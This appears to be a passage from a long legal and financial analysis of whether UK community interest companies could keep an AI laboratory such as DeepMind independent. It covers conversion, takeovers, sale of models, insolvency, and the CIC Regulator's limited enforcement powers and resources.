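DeepMind Technologies, the company Google bought, is limited by shares. Its only share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, belongs to DeepMind Holdings, another British company, which belongs to Alphabet. Companies House records that DeepMind Holdings can also appoint and remove the directors. Neither of the two directors is a founder. One is an attorney with an address at Google's headquarters in California, and the other is a business executive in Dublin.

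Because the company has only one share, there are no minority shareholders to challenge a conversion in court, which is the usual worry. The holder of that share could pass every resolution alone, and the Regulator would then apply the community interest test. But the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* does not let anyone else start a conversion. Hassabis would have no vote, even if he ran the laboratory, had the support of every researcher in it and had $5bn available.

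Even with Google's agreement, DeepMind Technologies could not have converted directly into the global interest company, because a company limited by shares cannot become one limited by guarantee. There were three ways to get a CIC.

| Route | Google's consent | What the CIC would start with | Google's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert DeepMind Technologies | Needed | Whatever that company owned | Sole shareholder, with capped dividends |
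| Move the laboratory into a new guarantee CIC | Needed | Whatever Google sold or gave it | Funder and customer, perhaps also a member |
| Researchers resign and start a CIC | Not needed | Their skills and the money they raised | Competitor, unless it chose to fund them |

Converting DeepMind Technologies would have been the simplest option, but it would have left Google choosing the directors. The asset lock might also have covered very little. At the end of 2024 the company had no employees, because other Alphabet companies employ the people who work for it. The computers it owned had cost £709,000 and had no remaining value in the accounts. Its only intangible asset was £1.2m of goodwill, and most of its £687m of total assets was money that other Alphabet companies or the tax authorities owed it.

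Google could also have taken money out before the conversion, since an asset lock does not cover money already paid out. DeepMind paid its parent a dividend of £175m in 2023. The company may have owned more assets and employed more people during the talks, but an owner can rearrange its subsidiaries at any time before it signs.

### Paying Google for the technology

A new CIC limited by guarantee would have had to get the technology from Google. CIC law sets no price for such a transfer, because the asset lock restricts only what leaves a CIC. Google could have given everything away, but Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders and would have needed a good reason to give up a laboratory that Google had bought for $600m and then supported through years of losses.

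DeepMind's accounts would not have helped anyone set a fair price, because they record research as a cost and leave out the models it produces. They also don't show who owns the results. DeepMind does contract research for other Alphabet companies, and the customer often owns the results of such work. The founders might have negotiated independence for DeepMind Technologies and then found that another part of Google owned the patents.

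If the two sides had agreed on a price of $5bn, the founders' whole fundraising target would have gone to Google, leaving nothing for research. Google could not have taken shares as payment, because a company limited by guarantee has none, but it could have lent the CIC the purchase price. At 5%, the interest would have been $250m a year, on top of researchers' pay. If Google had taken the models as security, it could have reclaimed them after a missed payment, despite the asset lock.

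A licence would have been a cheaper solution. Google could have kept a permanent right to use everything DeepMind had already invented, and transferred the technology subject to that right. The CIC would never have owned the right, so it would not have been giving anything away. The lock would have applied in full only to inventions made after the transfer. That might have been acceptable for a laboratory in a fast-moving field, since the new inventions would soon have mattered more than the old ones.

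### Moving the researchers

When a business in Britain changes hands, its employees generally move to the new employer on their existing terms. They can refuse, but then they normally lose their jobs. A transfer of the whole laboratory would therefore have brought most of its British staff with it, at least initially.

Keeping staff would have been harder. Alphabet can pay people partly in its own shares, which a CIC limited by guarantee would have had to replace with cash. DeepMind's staff and related costs were £1,012m in 2024. The accounts do not say how much of that was in Alphabet shares, but if it was a quarter, the new company would have needed about £250m more each year. Google could have eased the transition by letting staff keep the awards they already had.

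The researchers could also have resigned and started again. English courts enforce a ban on working for competitors only if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs, so one could only have delayed them. They would have had to leave the code, data and models behind. The $5bn would have been a large sum for a new laboratory in 2018, and none of it would have gone to Google.

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did something similar when he left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that has ordinary shares but whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Dean said it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

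Google has agreed to invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing. Google was evidently willing to back an independent laboratory with a public purpose when it could own part of that laboratory and did not have to give up one of its own. A CIC limited by guarantee could not have offered Google a stake.

### Fifteen billion dollars without a share

If Google had signed the 2018 term sheet, it would have funded a laboratory it did not own. The $15bn, spread evenly over ten years, would have come to $1.5bn a year, or about £1.1bn at $1.35 to the pound. That would have easily covered DeepMind's 2019 expenses of £717m, but by 2024 its running costs had reached £1,114m, almost exactly the yearly payment. More than nine-tenths of that went on staff and related costs, which suggests that other parts of Google paid for most of the training of models. An independent DeepMind would have had to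 pay for that as well.

Google could then have steered the laboratory without any votes by making each year's payment depend on more work for Google's products. If the founders had also raised their $5bn, they could have refused and carried on for about five years at 2019 costs, or a little over three at 2024 costs. With only Hoffman's $1bn, they would have had about a year.

The CIC rules would hardly have restrained Google from attaching conditions to its funding, because such conditions are not transfers of assets. The directors could have accepted them as long as the work still benefited the community and fell within the company's objects. Ordinary company law restrains funders slightly more, since a funder whose instructions the directors usually follow can count as a "shadow director" and owe the company some of the same duties. But Google could probably have avoided that by setting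 conditions and leaving the board free to turn the money down.

The founders could have dealt with the problem better in the contract, by asking for fixed payments that Google could not withhold over research priorities, several years' notice before it stopped paying, and a right to buy computing power elsewhere. Payment in advance would have been better still. If the laboratory had received the whole $15bn at the start and earned 4% a year, it could have spent $600m a year, about 60% of its 2019 expenses, without drawing on the original sum.

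Google had little apparent reason to accept such terms. It would have lost the power to direct the laboratory while spending more on it each year than DeepMind's entire costs at the time.

### The owner's refusal

A CIC could have solved some of the founders' problems. Its asset lock would have assured Hoffman and other backers that nobody could later turn their $1bn into private profit, and the independent members would not have had to guard the articles indefinitely. A CIC can also serve the whole world, so the founders did not need to invent a new kind of company for that purpose.

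None of this would have given Google a reason to give up control of the laboratory, and the permanence of a CIC might have made it more reluctant. With three of nine votes in an ordinary company limited by guarantee, Google could have hoped to eventually persuade the others to return the laboratory. CIC status would have ruled that out, and it would not have stopped the laboratory from selling its best model to Microsoft at full price, which Google would surely have wanted to prevent.

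Google's behaviour suggests that it valued control of DeepMind very highly. DeepMind lost £477m in 2019, and an owner that cared only about the next few years' profits might have been glad to give it up. Google kept it. In April 2023, Google DeepMind announced that the laboratory would merge with Google's own Brain team, which tied it more closely to the rest of the company. Anyone trying to separate the two now would first have to decide which people and projects belong to the laboratory and which to Google.

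The refusal arguably helped DeepMind. Axios points out that Google's cash spared it the search for funding that occupies its rivals, and Hassabis said the laboratory felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about raising revenue. An independent DeepMind with $5bn might have run out of money just as training costs rose sharply, and then had to accept whatever terms a new backer offered.

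But a laboratory that relies on its owner's patience has no protection if that patience runs out. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work". Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports Google's assurance that the laboratory will keep its research autonomy, which, like the assurances of 2014, depends on Google honouring it.

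The founders could have made DeepMind a CIC without Google's permission only before they sold it, and only if the other shareholders had agreed. If the $600m price reflected the profits Google expected, the 35% cap on a CIC's dividends would have cut it to about $210m, and the limit on each share's dividend, then still in force, would have cut it further. Google might also have withdrawn, leaving DeepMind to find another source of money and computers.

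## Change of control, sale, insolvency and closure

If DeepMind had been a CIC limited by shares in 2014, Google could still have bought it. Shareholders in a CIC can sell their shares to anyone the directors will accept, and the company remains a CIC under its new owner. At least one large CIC has changed owners in this way.

### A CIC that changed owners twice

ECT Recycling, which collected household waste for local councils, became a CIC in December 2005. It belonged to ECT, a well-known social enterprise that also ran buses. In 2008 ECT sold it to May Gurney, a maintenance company listed on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. ECT Recycling had a yearly turnover of £46.9m, and May Gurney paid £3.4m for the shares and took on up to £11.9m of debt and hire-purchase liabilities.

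According to *One, two, three*, a report in the trade magazine *Resource*, the sale surprised some people in the industry, who had seen ECT as proof that a community organisation could compete with private companies. Stephen Sears, who had led ECT's development, replied that May Gurney's commercial strength would help win bigger contracts.

Some people also wondered how a company with an asset lock could belong to a private firm. The lock restricts what a CIC does with its own assets, but ECT owned the shares, so it received the £3.4m. It promised to spend the money on services such as community transport.

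May Gurney could take only capped dividends from the CIC, but it had other reasons to buy. Its chief executive said the deal improved its capabilities and its relationships with local councils. A technology company might want control of an AI laboratory for similar reasons.

In July 2013 Kier, a larger services group, bought all of May Gurney for about £221m, according to *Kier completes May Gurney acquisition*. The CIC took Kier's name two days later, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for KIER RECYCLING CIC (03153490)*. Kier bought the company that owned the CIC's shares, so it did not have to buy the shares separately. If the CIC's directors had a power to refuse new shareholders, they could not have used it, because the CIC's shareholder had not changed.

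The law did not require the Regulator's approval for either takeover. The CIC was still filing documents in April 2026, according to CorpSignals' *Kier Recycling Cic*, and its latest accounts use an audit exemption for subsidiaries. Company law allows this exemption when a British parent guarantees the subsidiary's debts. A new owner can therefore do without an auditor, one of the few outsiders likely to notice a CIC selling things to its owner too cheaply.

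Control of the example laboratory would cost much more. At £700 a share, a buyer would pay about £350m for just over half the shares, enough to replace the directors, or £525m for three-quarters, enough to change the articles. The buyer still could not move the models into its own company for less than they were worth. But it could decide what the laboratory researched and whether the laboratory kept competing with the buyer's own products, because dropping a project does not transfer any assets.

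### Hopper's argument

Andy Hopper, who chairs CommonAI's CIC, believes CICs are safe from takeovers. *Industrial Strategy for the UK* (Hopper, 2026) proposes a "UK Digital Commons" of shared software, data and designs, which companies would use to build their own products. CICs would do the central engineering work because they "do not have shareholders so cannot be bought and will remain UK assets".

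Hopper's claim is not true of all CICs. Some have shareholders, and ECT Recycling's shareholders sold the company. Hopper was presumably thinking of CICs limited by guarantee, such as lowRISC, for which the argument is much stronger. A bidder has no shares to buy, and the members cannot share out the company's money among themselves. If DeepMind had been a CIC limited by guarantee, Google could not have acquired it by buying its shares.

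The claim that CICs will remain UK assets is weaker. A British company cannot simply move its registration abroad, but nothing in the CIC rules requires its members, directors or customers to be British. A CIC can sell its technology to a foreign company at full price. Hopper also expects most of the shared technology to become open source eventually, and then anyone in the world could use it. The government can block some foreign purchases of sensitive technology, including AI, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but that Act applies to ordinary companies too.

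### Taking control of a guarantee company

Someone who wants to control a guarantee CIC needs votes among its members or directors. Suppose the laboratory had chosen this form, its five members were also its directors, and a cloud company provided most of its money.

The Regulator's model *Articles of Association* for large guarantee companies let the directors appoint new directors by majority vote. Three of the five directors, worried about next year's budget, appoint four of the cloud company's managers. Seven of the nine directors now support the cloud company. In most guarantee companies the directors also decide who can become a member, so the new board admits 20 of the cloud company's employees. These employees now hold 20 of the 25 members' votes, or 80%, and can change any article that is not compulsory or specially protected.

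The CIC has not transferred any assets or needed the Regulator's consent for anything. Under the Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004, the Regulator can replace the members of a CIC limited by guarantee only if the CIC appears to be an excluded company, such as a political party.

General company law gives some protection. Directors must use their powers for the purposes for which they were given, and must not accept payment from outsiders for their decisions. A court could cancel the new memberships if the directors had created them to outvote the existing members. But one of the two outvoted directors would probably have to bring the case, and the majority would say they had acted to secure the laboratory's funding.

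In ordinary companies, members who are not directors have more freedom and can generally vote in their own interests. But in *Children's Investment Fund Foundation (UK) v Attorney General and Others* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that members of a charitable company owe a duty of loyalty to its purposes, as Chambers' *Charitable company members must be single mindedly loyal to the purposes* explains. The charity's two founders had fallen out, and one had agreed to leave if the charity made a grant to a new charity. The deal needed the members' approval, and the court ordered the one member without a conflict of interest to vote for it.

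It is not clear whether members of a CIC owe the same duty. The 2004 Act treats a CIC as non-charitable even if all its purposes are charitable, so a member might be free to accept a bidder's money and vote as the bidder wished. The asset lock would not prevent this, because the money would not come from the CIC. There appears to be no judgment on the point, or on any contested takeover of a CIC.

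Courts hear disputes over who runs other companies limited by guarantee. In *Mr Richard Furse v Mrs Anne Reed*, Barnett ruled on the 2021 election of directors at the Aston Martin Owners Club and refused the declaration the claimant wanted. Members of an AI laboratory might well go to court over a board election too.

Control can also pass on death. If deaths leave a company limited by guarantee with no members or directors, the model articles let the executors of the last member to die appoint a new director. A founder who is the only member and director should therefore not rely on the model articles alone.

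### Articles that make a takeover harder

Founders can block most of these routes by writing protections into the articles in advance. The simplest is a limit on membership. For example, the articles could cap any organisation at 10% of the votes, including those held by its employees and subsidiaries, and require existing members to approve new members.

The Regulator's *CIC model constitutions* include one for companies with more members than directors, which gives members "a strong role" in governance. An outsider would find it harder to win over 500 members than five. But if anyone can join, an organised group can sign up several hundred supporters just before an election. A one-year wait before new members can vote would make this tactic much less useful.

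Founders should also check whether the chair has a casting vote. The model articles give the chair one and let the directors choose the chair. On a board of six, a funder with three nominees could control every decision if one of them was the chair. Without the casting vote, the funder would need a fourth director's vote.

The notes to the model suggest that founders may require named directors, or directors who represent particular interests, to be present before the board can take decisions. A director chosen for expertise in AI safety could then block a decision by staying away. This veto is crude, because it stops all the board's other business. It is also insecure, because a majority of the members can remove any director.

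Giving the veto to an independent member, such as a university or a safety organisation, is usually safer. The articles could require its consent before the company admitted members, changed how it appointed directors, sold a model or used one as security for a loan. They should also require its consent to any change in these rules. Members can amend any article if they all agree, but the independent member would be one of them, so its consent would still be needed.

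The charity that receives the laboratory's assets on closure would be a poor choice of independent member, because it could gain well over £1bn by agreeing to sell everything and close. An organisation that depends on the laboratory for grants would also find it hard to refuse consent. Any veto can also block a merger or loan that the laboratory needs to survive. The articles should set a deadline for the independent member's decision and name a replacement in case that organisation closes.

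Because of what happened to ECT Recycling, a share CIC also needs a clause for when a company that owns shares in the laboratory gets a new owner. The clause could suspend that company's votes until the other shareholders or the independent member approved the new owner. Otherwise, a buyer could get round the directors' power to refuse new shareholders by buying an existing one.

### Selling the models for £2bn

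A buyer can acquire the technology without taking control of the company. The asset lock would permit the example laboratory to sell all its models, code and patents to a large technology company for £2bn, if that were their full market value. The laboratory's objects would not bind the buyer, which could use the models in any lawful way. Many of the researchers would probably move to the buyer too.

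If almost all of the £2bn counted as taxable profit, corporation tax at 25% would come to about £500m, leaving the laboratory £1.5bn. That would pay for £150m of safety research a year for ten years, even if the money earned no interest. But the laboratory would be starting again without its models or much of its staff, and it would have no say over what the buyer did next.

In a guarantee CIC, the lock would apply to the whole £1.5bn. In a CIC with private shareholders, it would protect less, because a profit from selling models counts towards distributable profits. If the laboratory had no earlier profits or losses, its shareholders could receive 35% of the £1.5bn, or £525m, more than five times what they had invested.

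The shareholders might be able to take more over time, because undistributed profits count again towards the next year's maximum. If the laboratory paid the maximum each year and spent nothing, it would pay out about £1.33bn within five years. If it closed straight after the sale, the shareholders would get back only their £100m, plus any dividends already due. They would therefore have a strong reason to keep an almost empty company open.

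The Regulator could object that a company that did little except pay dividends no longer satisfied the community interest test. Founders could give clearer protection by writing an article that bars the company from paying private dividends out of the proceeds of selling models.

### Who could stop the sale

A sale at full value does not need the Regulator's approval. The 2004 Act lets the Regulator restrict a CIC's transactions, for example where necessary to protect its property, but a fair price protects the value of that property. After the sale, a company that spent its £1.5bn on safety research would easily pass the community interest test. The Regulator would have a much better case for intervening if the price looked too low, but might not hear about the sale until after it was completed.

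The community has even less power. Members of the public can complain to the Regulator, but they have no vote and no right of appeal. The *Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* require a CIC to report each year on the steps, "if any", that it took to consult the people its activities affect. The laboratory could therefore sell without consulting anyone, as long as it reported this afterwards.

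Under the model articles, members can pass a special resolution ordering the directors not to sell, but it cannot undo anything the directors have already done. In a share CIC, the members with the most votes would often be the investors, who could gain up to £525m in the first year alone.

A purpose clause restricting sales would give a single member a better chance of stopping one. For example, the objects might say that the laboratory will develop AI models only under outside safety testing, and will not sell or exclusively license a model unless the buyer accepts the same testing. Any member could then ask a court to stop a sale that broke this rule, as long as the directors had not yet signed a contract.

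The clause would be much less useful once they had signed. The Companies Act 2006 generally protects a buyer who deals with a company in good faith, even if the company's constitution did not allow the directors to make the deal. This protection is narrower when the seller is a charity, but a CIC is not a charity. The member might then be able to sue the directors on the company's behalf, while the buyer kept the models.

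The clause would also not bind the buyer after a permitted sale. The laboratory would have to put the testing requirement in the contract. Licensing the models would be better than selling them, because the laboratory could then end the licence if the buyer skipped a test. An outside body could also be a party to the contract, so that it could enforce the contract even if the laboratory had closed.

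A complete ban on sales would be riskier than a clause that sets conditions for them. If the laboratory ran short of money, it might be unable to protect its models from theft or fix their faults. The clause would let it sell to a careful buyer who could do both.

### Borrowing against the models

A lender can gain influence without buying anything. The CIC Regulator warns that a loan may come with covenants, or promises about how the borrower will run its business. They can restrict dividends, further borrowing and the use of whatever the loan pays for. A lender could also require the laboratory to reach £50m in sales by the end of the year. To avoid a default, the directors might release a product before they had finished testing it.

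If the laboratory offers its models as security and fails to repay, the lender can normally have them sold. The lender cannot simply keep a £2bn model for a £200m debt, because any surplus belongs to the laboratory. The laboratory still loses the model, possibly to a competitor or to the lender's business partner.

Suppose the laboratory becomes insolvent, owing £200m to a lender with security over its models and £100m to computing suppliers and other unsecured creditors. In a hurried sale, the models fetch £150m and everything else fetches £30m. The lender takes the £150m and is still owed £50m, so it shares the £30m with the other creditors. Unsecured debts now total £150m, so each creditor gets 20p for every £1 of unsecured debt. These sums leave out professional fees and the wages and taxes that the law puts ahead of most other debts.

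| | Owed or invested | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lender with security over the models | £200m | £160m |
| Other creditors | £100m | £20m |
| Shareholders | £100m | Nothing |
| Asset-locked body named in the articles | – | Nothing |

An administrator, the professional who takes over an insolvent company, works for its creditors as a whole and would normally look for the best price. The administrator would probably choose a careless buyer who offered £150m over a careful one who offered £120m. The purpose clause might not help, since administrators have their own statutory powers to sell a company's property. The Regulator could not keep control of the laboratory either. It can appoint a manager to run a troubled CIC, but must end the appointment when an administrator or liquidator takes over.

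The directors might not be able to keep the models from the lender by first giving them to a charity. If the models were security for the loan, the lender's rights would normally follow them. If they were not, an administrator could still ask a court to reverse a gift made in the two years before the insolvency, if the company was already unable to pay its debts or became unable to because of the gift.

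Founders who want to keep a model out of creditors' hands need to act while the company is healthy. They could ban the use of models as security, or put the most sensitive ones in a separate asset-locked body that does not borrow. Either choice would make loans more expensive, because the models are probably the best security an AI laboratory has.

### Closing a solvent company

A CIC that can pay its debts may close through a formal winding-up, in which a liquidator sells or distributes the company's assets. After paying creditors and returning any paid-up share capital, the liquidator passes the rest to an asset-locked body.

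The articles usually name that body, but the 2005 Regulations let the Regulator choose a different one in some cases, including when the named body is itself closing, or when a member or director objects to it and the Regulator agrees. The Regulator must consult the members and directors where practicable. Any member or director can appeal within three weeks, but the people the company was meant to help cannot.

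Founders should choose a recipient suited to the assets. A small charity that teaches children to code may have no way to keep a dangerous model safe from hackers. It could also sell the model at full value the day after receiving it, if its own purposes allowed this. A laboratory that would rather delete such a model than pass it on should say so in its objects and delete the model before a liquidator is appointed, since a liquidator's job is to get value from the assets.

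Most small companies close more cheaply by asking Companies House to strike them off the register. A CIC that does this must send the Regulator a copy of its application, and the Regulator can later ask a court to put the company back on the register. The *Community Interest Companies Guidance* allows a CIC that has paid its debts to transfer its remaining assets to the body named in its articles. It must do this before the registrar strikes it off, because anything it still owns at that point, such as a forgotten patent, normally passes to the Crown.

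### Leaving CIC status

A CIC can change its status without closing only by becoming a charity, either as a company or as a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form that only charities can use. The Act forbids a CIC from converting into a registered society unless ministers make regulations to allow it.

To become a charitable company in England and Wales, a CIC needs a special resolution and a statement from the Charity Commission that it will qualify as a charity. The Regulator then checks for obstacles such as an unfinished audit that the Regulator ordered, a suspended director or a petition to wind up the company. An unfinished investigation is not one of these obstacles, so a CIC could convert while the Regulator was still investigating it, unless the Regulator had first used one of the other powers, such as ordering an audit. After converting, it would answer to the Charity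 Commission, which also has strong powers.

The Regulator does not have to approve the new objects, but they must be exclusively charitable. The example laboratory might have to stop selling software to banks or move that work into a subsidiary. Its shareholders would also lose their dividends. As with conversion into a CIC, holders of 15% of the shares who had not voted for the change could ask a court to cancel it.

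The court can arrange for the company to buy the objectors' shares, but the Act does not set a price. 15% of the laboratory's shares would cost £15m at paid-up value and £105m at £700 a share. The Regulations normally forbid a CIC to pay more than paid-up value, and it is unclear whether a court could order it to pay more.

A CIC cannot become an ordinary company, even if every member and the Regulator agree. It can switch between being a private and a public limited company, but remains a CIC.

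This rule applies to the company, not its business. The founders could set up an ordinary company, raise £2bn from investors, and have it buy the laboratory's models at full value. The new company could then hire the same researchers and carry on in the same building without a dividend cap. The CIC could keep the proceeds for its purpose, or close and pass most of them to a charity.

The public would receive a fair sum if the price was right, but the founders would be on both sides of the deal and would know far more about the models than anyone else. The same model can be worth £61m or £598m under two honest forecasts, and the founders would have good reason to prefer the lower value. An independent member with a veto over sales could insist on an outside valuation or block the sale.

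## Reporting to the Regulator and enforcing the rules

An independent member with a veto can stop a bad deal, but a CIC is not legally required to have one. By law, every CIC must publish an annual report, and the Regulator can investigate a company, freeze its property and replace its directors. A laboratory that is a CIC gets this supervision without adding anything to its articles.

### The annual report

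The directors of a CIC must prepare a CIC report for every financial year, on form CIC34, and send it to Companies House with a £15 fee. Companies House publishes the report and forwards a copy to the Regulator. Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, it must contain:

- a "fair and accurate description" of how the company's activities benefited the community
- any steps the company took to consult the people it affects, and the outcome
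- information about directors' pay
- the value of any assets it transferred for less than full consideration
- any dividends for that year and the previous four, with an explanation of how the latest ones comply with the cap
- the rate and the cap for any loan with performance-related interest.

Most CICs use a simplified version of the form, which is for companies with no dividends or performance-related interest to report. The CIC Regulator's *CIC34* page calls the report an opportunity to showcase the company's work and says it "does not have to be especially detailed". That is sensible for a repair café, but under the same rules the example laboratory could probably describe a year's work on a £2bn business in a few paragraphs.

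The rules on reporting pay are stricter for bigger companies. According to Better Regulation's *Regulation 22 Amendment of regulation 26*, a large or medium-sized CIC must give the pay information that company law already requires in its accounts. This is the total for all directors and, once that total reaches £200,000, the amount for the highest-paid director. The company does not have to disclose the other directors' individual pay, or that of any researcher who is not a director.

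A laboratory can also leave out of its report most of what an outsider would want to know about its use of AI, including its customers, the models it licensed at what the directors considered full value, and the safety tests it cancelled. The Regulations do not require anyone outside the company to check the report.

It can also arrive very late. A private company normally has nine months after its financial year ends to file, so a deal from the first week of the year might not appear for 21 months. By then, newer models could have replaced the one the laboratory sold.

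The Regulator's staff have little time for each report. They dealt with 23,202 reports and 8,376 successful applications in 2024–25. The CIC Regulator's *Regulator's status, role, function and location* (2024) puts the office's staff at seven, so each handled about 4,500 documents on average, or roughly 20 every working day.

### What the Regulator can do

Sections 41 to 51 of the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* set out the Regulator's powers to deal with problems in a CIC. Under section 41, the Regulator may use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs, so a minor breach might not justify formal action.

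The more intrusive powers also depend on what the Act calls the company default condition. The Regulator must consider it necessary to act for at least one of these reasons:

- there has been misconduct or mismanagement in running the company
- the company's property needs protection, or the company might not use it properly
- the company is failing the community interest test
- the company has community interest objects but is doing nothing to pursue them.

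| Power | Extra condition | Who can challenge it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the company (s. 42) | None | No appeal under the Act |
| Order an audit (s. 43) | None | No appeal under the Act |
| Sue in the company's name (s. 44) | Written notice to the company | Any director, in court |
| Appoint a director (s. 45) | Company default | The company, to the Appeal Officer |
| Remove or suspend a director (s. 46) | Company default and 14 days' notice | The director, in court |
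| Appoint a manager (s. 47) | Company default | The company, to the Appeal Officer |
| Take over or freeze property (s. 48) | Company default | The company, to the Appeal Officer; for some orders, also the person who must obey |
| Transfer shares or replace members (s. 49) | The CIC has become an excluded company, such as a political party | The company and the people who lose their shares or membership, to the Appeal Officer |
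| Ask a court to wind the company up (s. 50) | The court must find it just and equitable | In court |
| Ask a court to restore a dissolved CIC (s. 51) | None | In court |

An investigator can demand documents and information from the company "or any other person", which would include a customer, a cloud supplier or a former employee. Confidential legal advice and some information held by banks are exempt. A court can punish anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, and knowingly giving false information is an offence. *Supervision by Regulator*, part of the government's explanatory notes to the Act, mentions accountants as an example of the outside experts the Regulator can bring in. For a laboratory, the Regulator could choose someone who knows how to test and value AI models.

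An audit is a narrower tool because it covers only the annual accounts. The Regulator has to pay for it, and a company as large as the example laboratory would already have an auditor.

Section 44 lets the Regulator bring a claim in the company's name when directors have harmed the company and will not sue themselves. Any damages belong to the company, but the Regulator must cover the company's legal costs.

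A director appointed by the Regulator has the same powers as the other directors, and the company cannot remove that person. But the other directors keep their powers, so on a board of five they could outvote the appointee every time. A manager can be much more effective, because the Regulator can give the manager some or all of the directors' functions and stop the directors from exercising them. The company pays the manager out of its income.

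The Regulator's powers over property are probably the most useful if the danger is that someone will copy a model and leave. The Regulator can forbid the company to enter into particular transactions, and can order anyone holding the company's property not to part with it. Unlike suspending a director, neither step requires 14 days' notice. Breaking such an order is an offence. The fine no longer has an upper limit in England and Wales, although the explanatory notes give a maximum of £5,000.

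The Regulator can also transfer a CIC's property to the Official Property Holder, a member of the Regulator's staff who keeps it safe as a trustee. This might work for a building, but it would be an odd arrangement for the weights of an advanced AI model, which need specialist engineers to protect them from hackers. The Regulator says the Official Property Holder has no staff and did not take over any property in 2024–25.

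Winding up the laboratory would usually be worse, because a liquidator would have to sell its assets or transfer them to another body, and the new owner could be less careful with its models.

The Act gives the Regulator no power to fine a CIC for breaching the asset lock, order a director to repay money, or cancel a sale. Each of these would need a court, although the Financial Conduct Authority can itself order repayment in an asset-locked community benefit society. The Regulator also cannot remove CIC status as a punishment. This limit protects the assets, because removing the status would release them from the lock.

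### Appeals

The Regulator must give reasons for an order to everyone who has a right of appeal. They then have two months to appeal to the Appeal Officer, who can hold a hearing and make enquiries with anyone. If the Regulator removes or suspends a director, the director appeals instead to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland.

The Act does not automatically suspend an order during an appeal, unlike the rules for community benefit societies. A laboratory appealing against a freeze on its models would still have to obey the freeze.

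The rights of appeal belong to companies and to people subject to an order. Someone who complains about a CIC and hears nothing has no right of appeal. They could ask the High Court to review the Regulator's decision, but the Act leaves so much to the Regulator's judgement that they would probably lose. They could also ask an MP to refer the matter to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who looks into poor administration but cannot run the investigation the Regulator declined to start.

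### Who else can sue

The company can sue its own directors, though this rarely happens while they are in charge. A new board might sue them, or a liquidator or administrator if the company fails.

A member can bring a claim on the company's behalf with the court's permission. The court will consider whether a director acting properly would pursue the case, and whether the other members have validly approved what happened. Any money won goes to the company. The member may have to pay the legal costs, although the court can order the company to cover them. Members can also go to court if the directors run the company in a way that unfairly harms the members' interests, but that remedy is better suited to an investor who has lost money than to a member worried about safety.

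Funders and customers can enforce their own contracts. A foundation that gave £10m on condition that the laboratory published its safety tests could sue if the laboratory did not publish them, whether or not the Regulator acted.

The Insolvency Service, a government agency, can investigate a CIC under the same powers it uses for ordinary companies. It can ask a court to close the CIC or ban its directors from running other companies. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies may refer a case to the Insolvency Service, for example if a CIC appears to be defrauding customers.

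The community has no standing to enforce the asset lock or the objects. If the laboratory's articles commit it to AI research for the benefit of the general public, a member of the public still cannot sue when it breaks that commitment. But a person with a sufficient interest in an English charity can bring proceedings about how it is run if the Charity Commission or a court allows it, and the Attorney General can act on the public's behalf. The 2004 Act has no equivalent for a CIC's beneficiaries.

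Founders can partly fill this gap by making a safety organisation a member, since any member can ask a court for permission to sue. They would also have to make sure the organisation could afford to sue.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone may complain to the Regulator, including people with no right to sue. In its policy of February 2026, the Regulator asks them to provide evidence and to try to settle the matter with the company first, unless that is clearly inappropriate. The Regulator then decides whether there is a serious concern and whether an investigation would be proportionate and necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. Under the policy, the Regulator expects to carry out formal investigations "only on rare occasions", in extreme circumstances.

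Complaints that might qualify include a breach of the asset lock that puts significant assets at risk, a pattern of deceiving customers, and a serious breach of directors' duties. The Regulator will not overrule a valid decision just because others disagree with it. That would almost certainly rule out a complaint that a laboratory had released a model too early, if its objects allowed the release.

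The policy also leaves decisions about who can become a member to the directors, provided they follow the proper procedure. Yet admitting 20 of a funder's employees as members is one of the easiest ways to take over a CIC limited by guarantee. The Regulator might look at an extreme case as a breach of directors' duties, but the policy gives outvoted members little reason to expect help.

Complainants do not normally learn what happens next. The Regulator neither confirms nor denies that an investigation exists, and does not usually publish the result. This protects innocent companies that news of an investigation could ruin, but it also makes the Regulator's work very hard to assess. The CIC Regulator's *Complaints about CICs* (2014) records that the office refused that year to say how many CICs it had investigated or forcibly closed since 2006. Its annual reports now give the number of formal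 investigations, but they do not count informal steps such as asking a company for assurances.

### Thirty-six complaints and no investigations

The Regulator's office received 36 complaints in 2024–25, fewer than one for every thousand CICs, and opened no formal investigations. Two complaints were about directors' pay, five were about financial mismanagement, and none were about the transfer of assets. Preston found that earlier annual reports also recorded no investigations. The 2022–23 report described the lack of investigations as "a fantastic achievement", though later reports have used more restrained language.

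A year without a complaint about asset transfers could mean that CICs almost never break the asset lock, or that outsiders cannot see when they do. The published information fits both explanations, because a company has to disclose only the undervalue transfers it admits to.

The office is also very small. Andy King, who became Regulator in February 2026, is also chief executive of Companies House, which looks after more than five million companies, so regulating CICs is not his main job. Preston reports that nine colleagues support King and describes the team as part-time, but in August 2024 the office said it had a part-time Regulator and seven staff, six of whom worked full-time.

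CICs paid £474,000 in fees, exactly £15 for each approved application and CIC report. Under the Act, those fees go to the government's general account, and the business department pays for the Regulator's office separately, so Preston overstates the office's budget by writing that it had £474,000 to work with. The office spent £380,212, about £93,000 less than CICs paid in fees.

That spending comes to about £10 a year for each CIC. The Charity Commission has £37.9m for more than 170,000 charities, or about £220 each. Charities have more complicated legal duties, so their regulator needs more money per organisation, but the difference is still very large.

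Doubling the fee for a CIC report to £30 would raise about £350,000 more a year, nearly enough to double the Regulator's spending, but the Regulator would benefit only if the department passed the money on.

### Cases that other bodies took up

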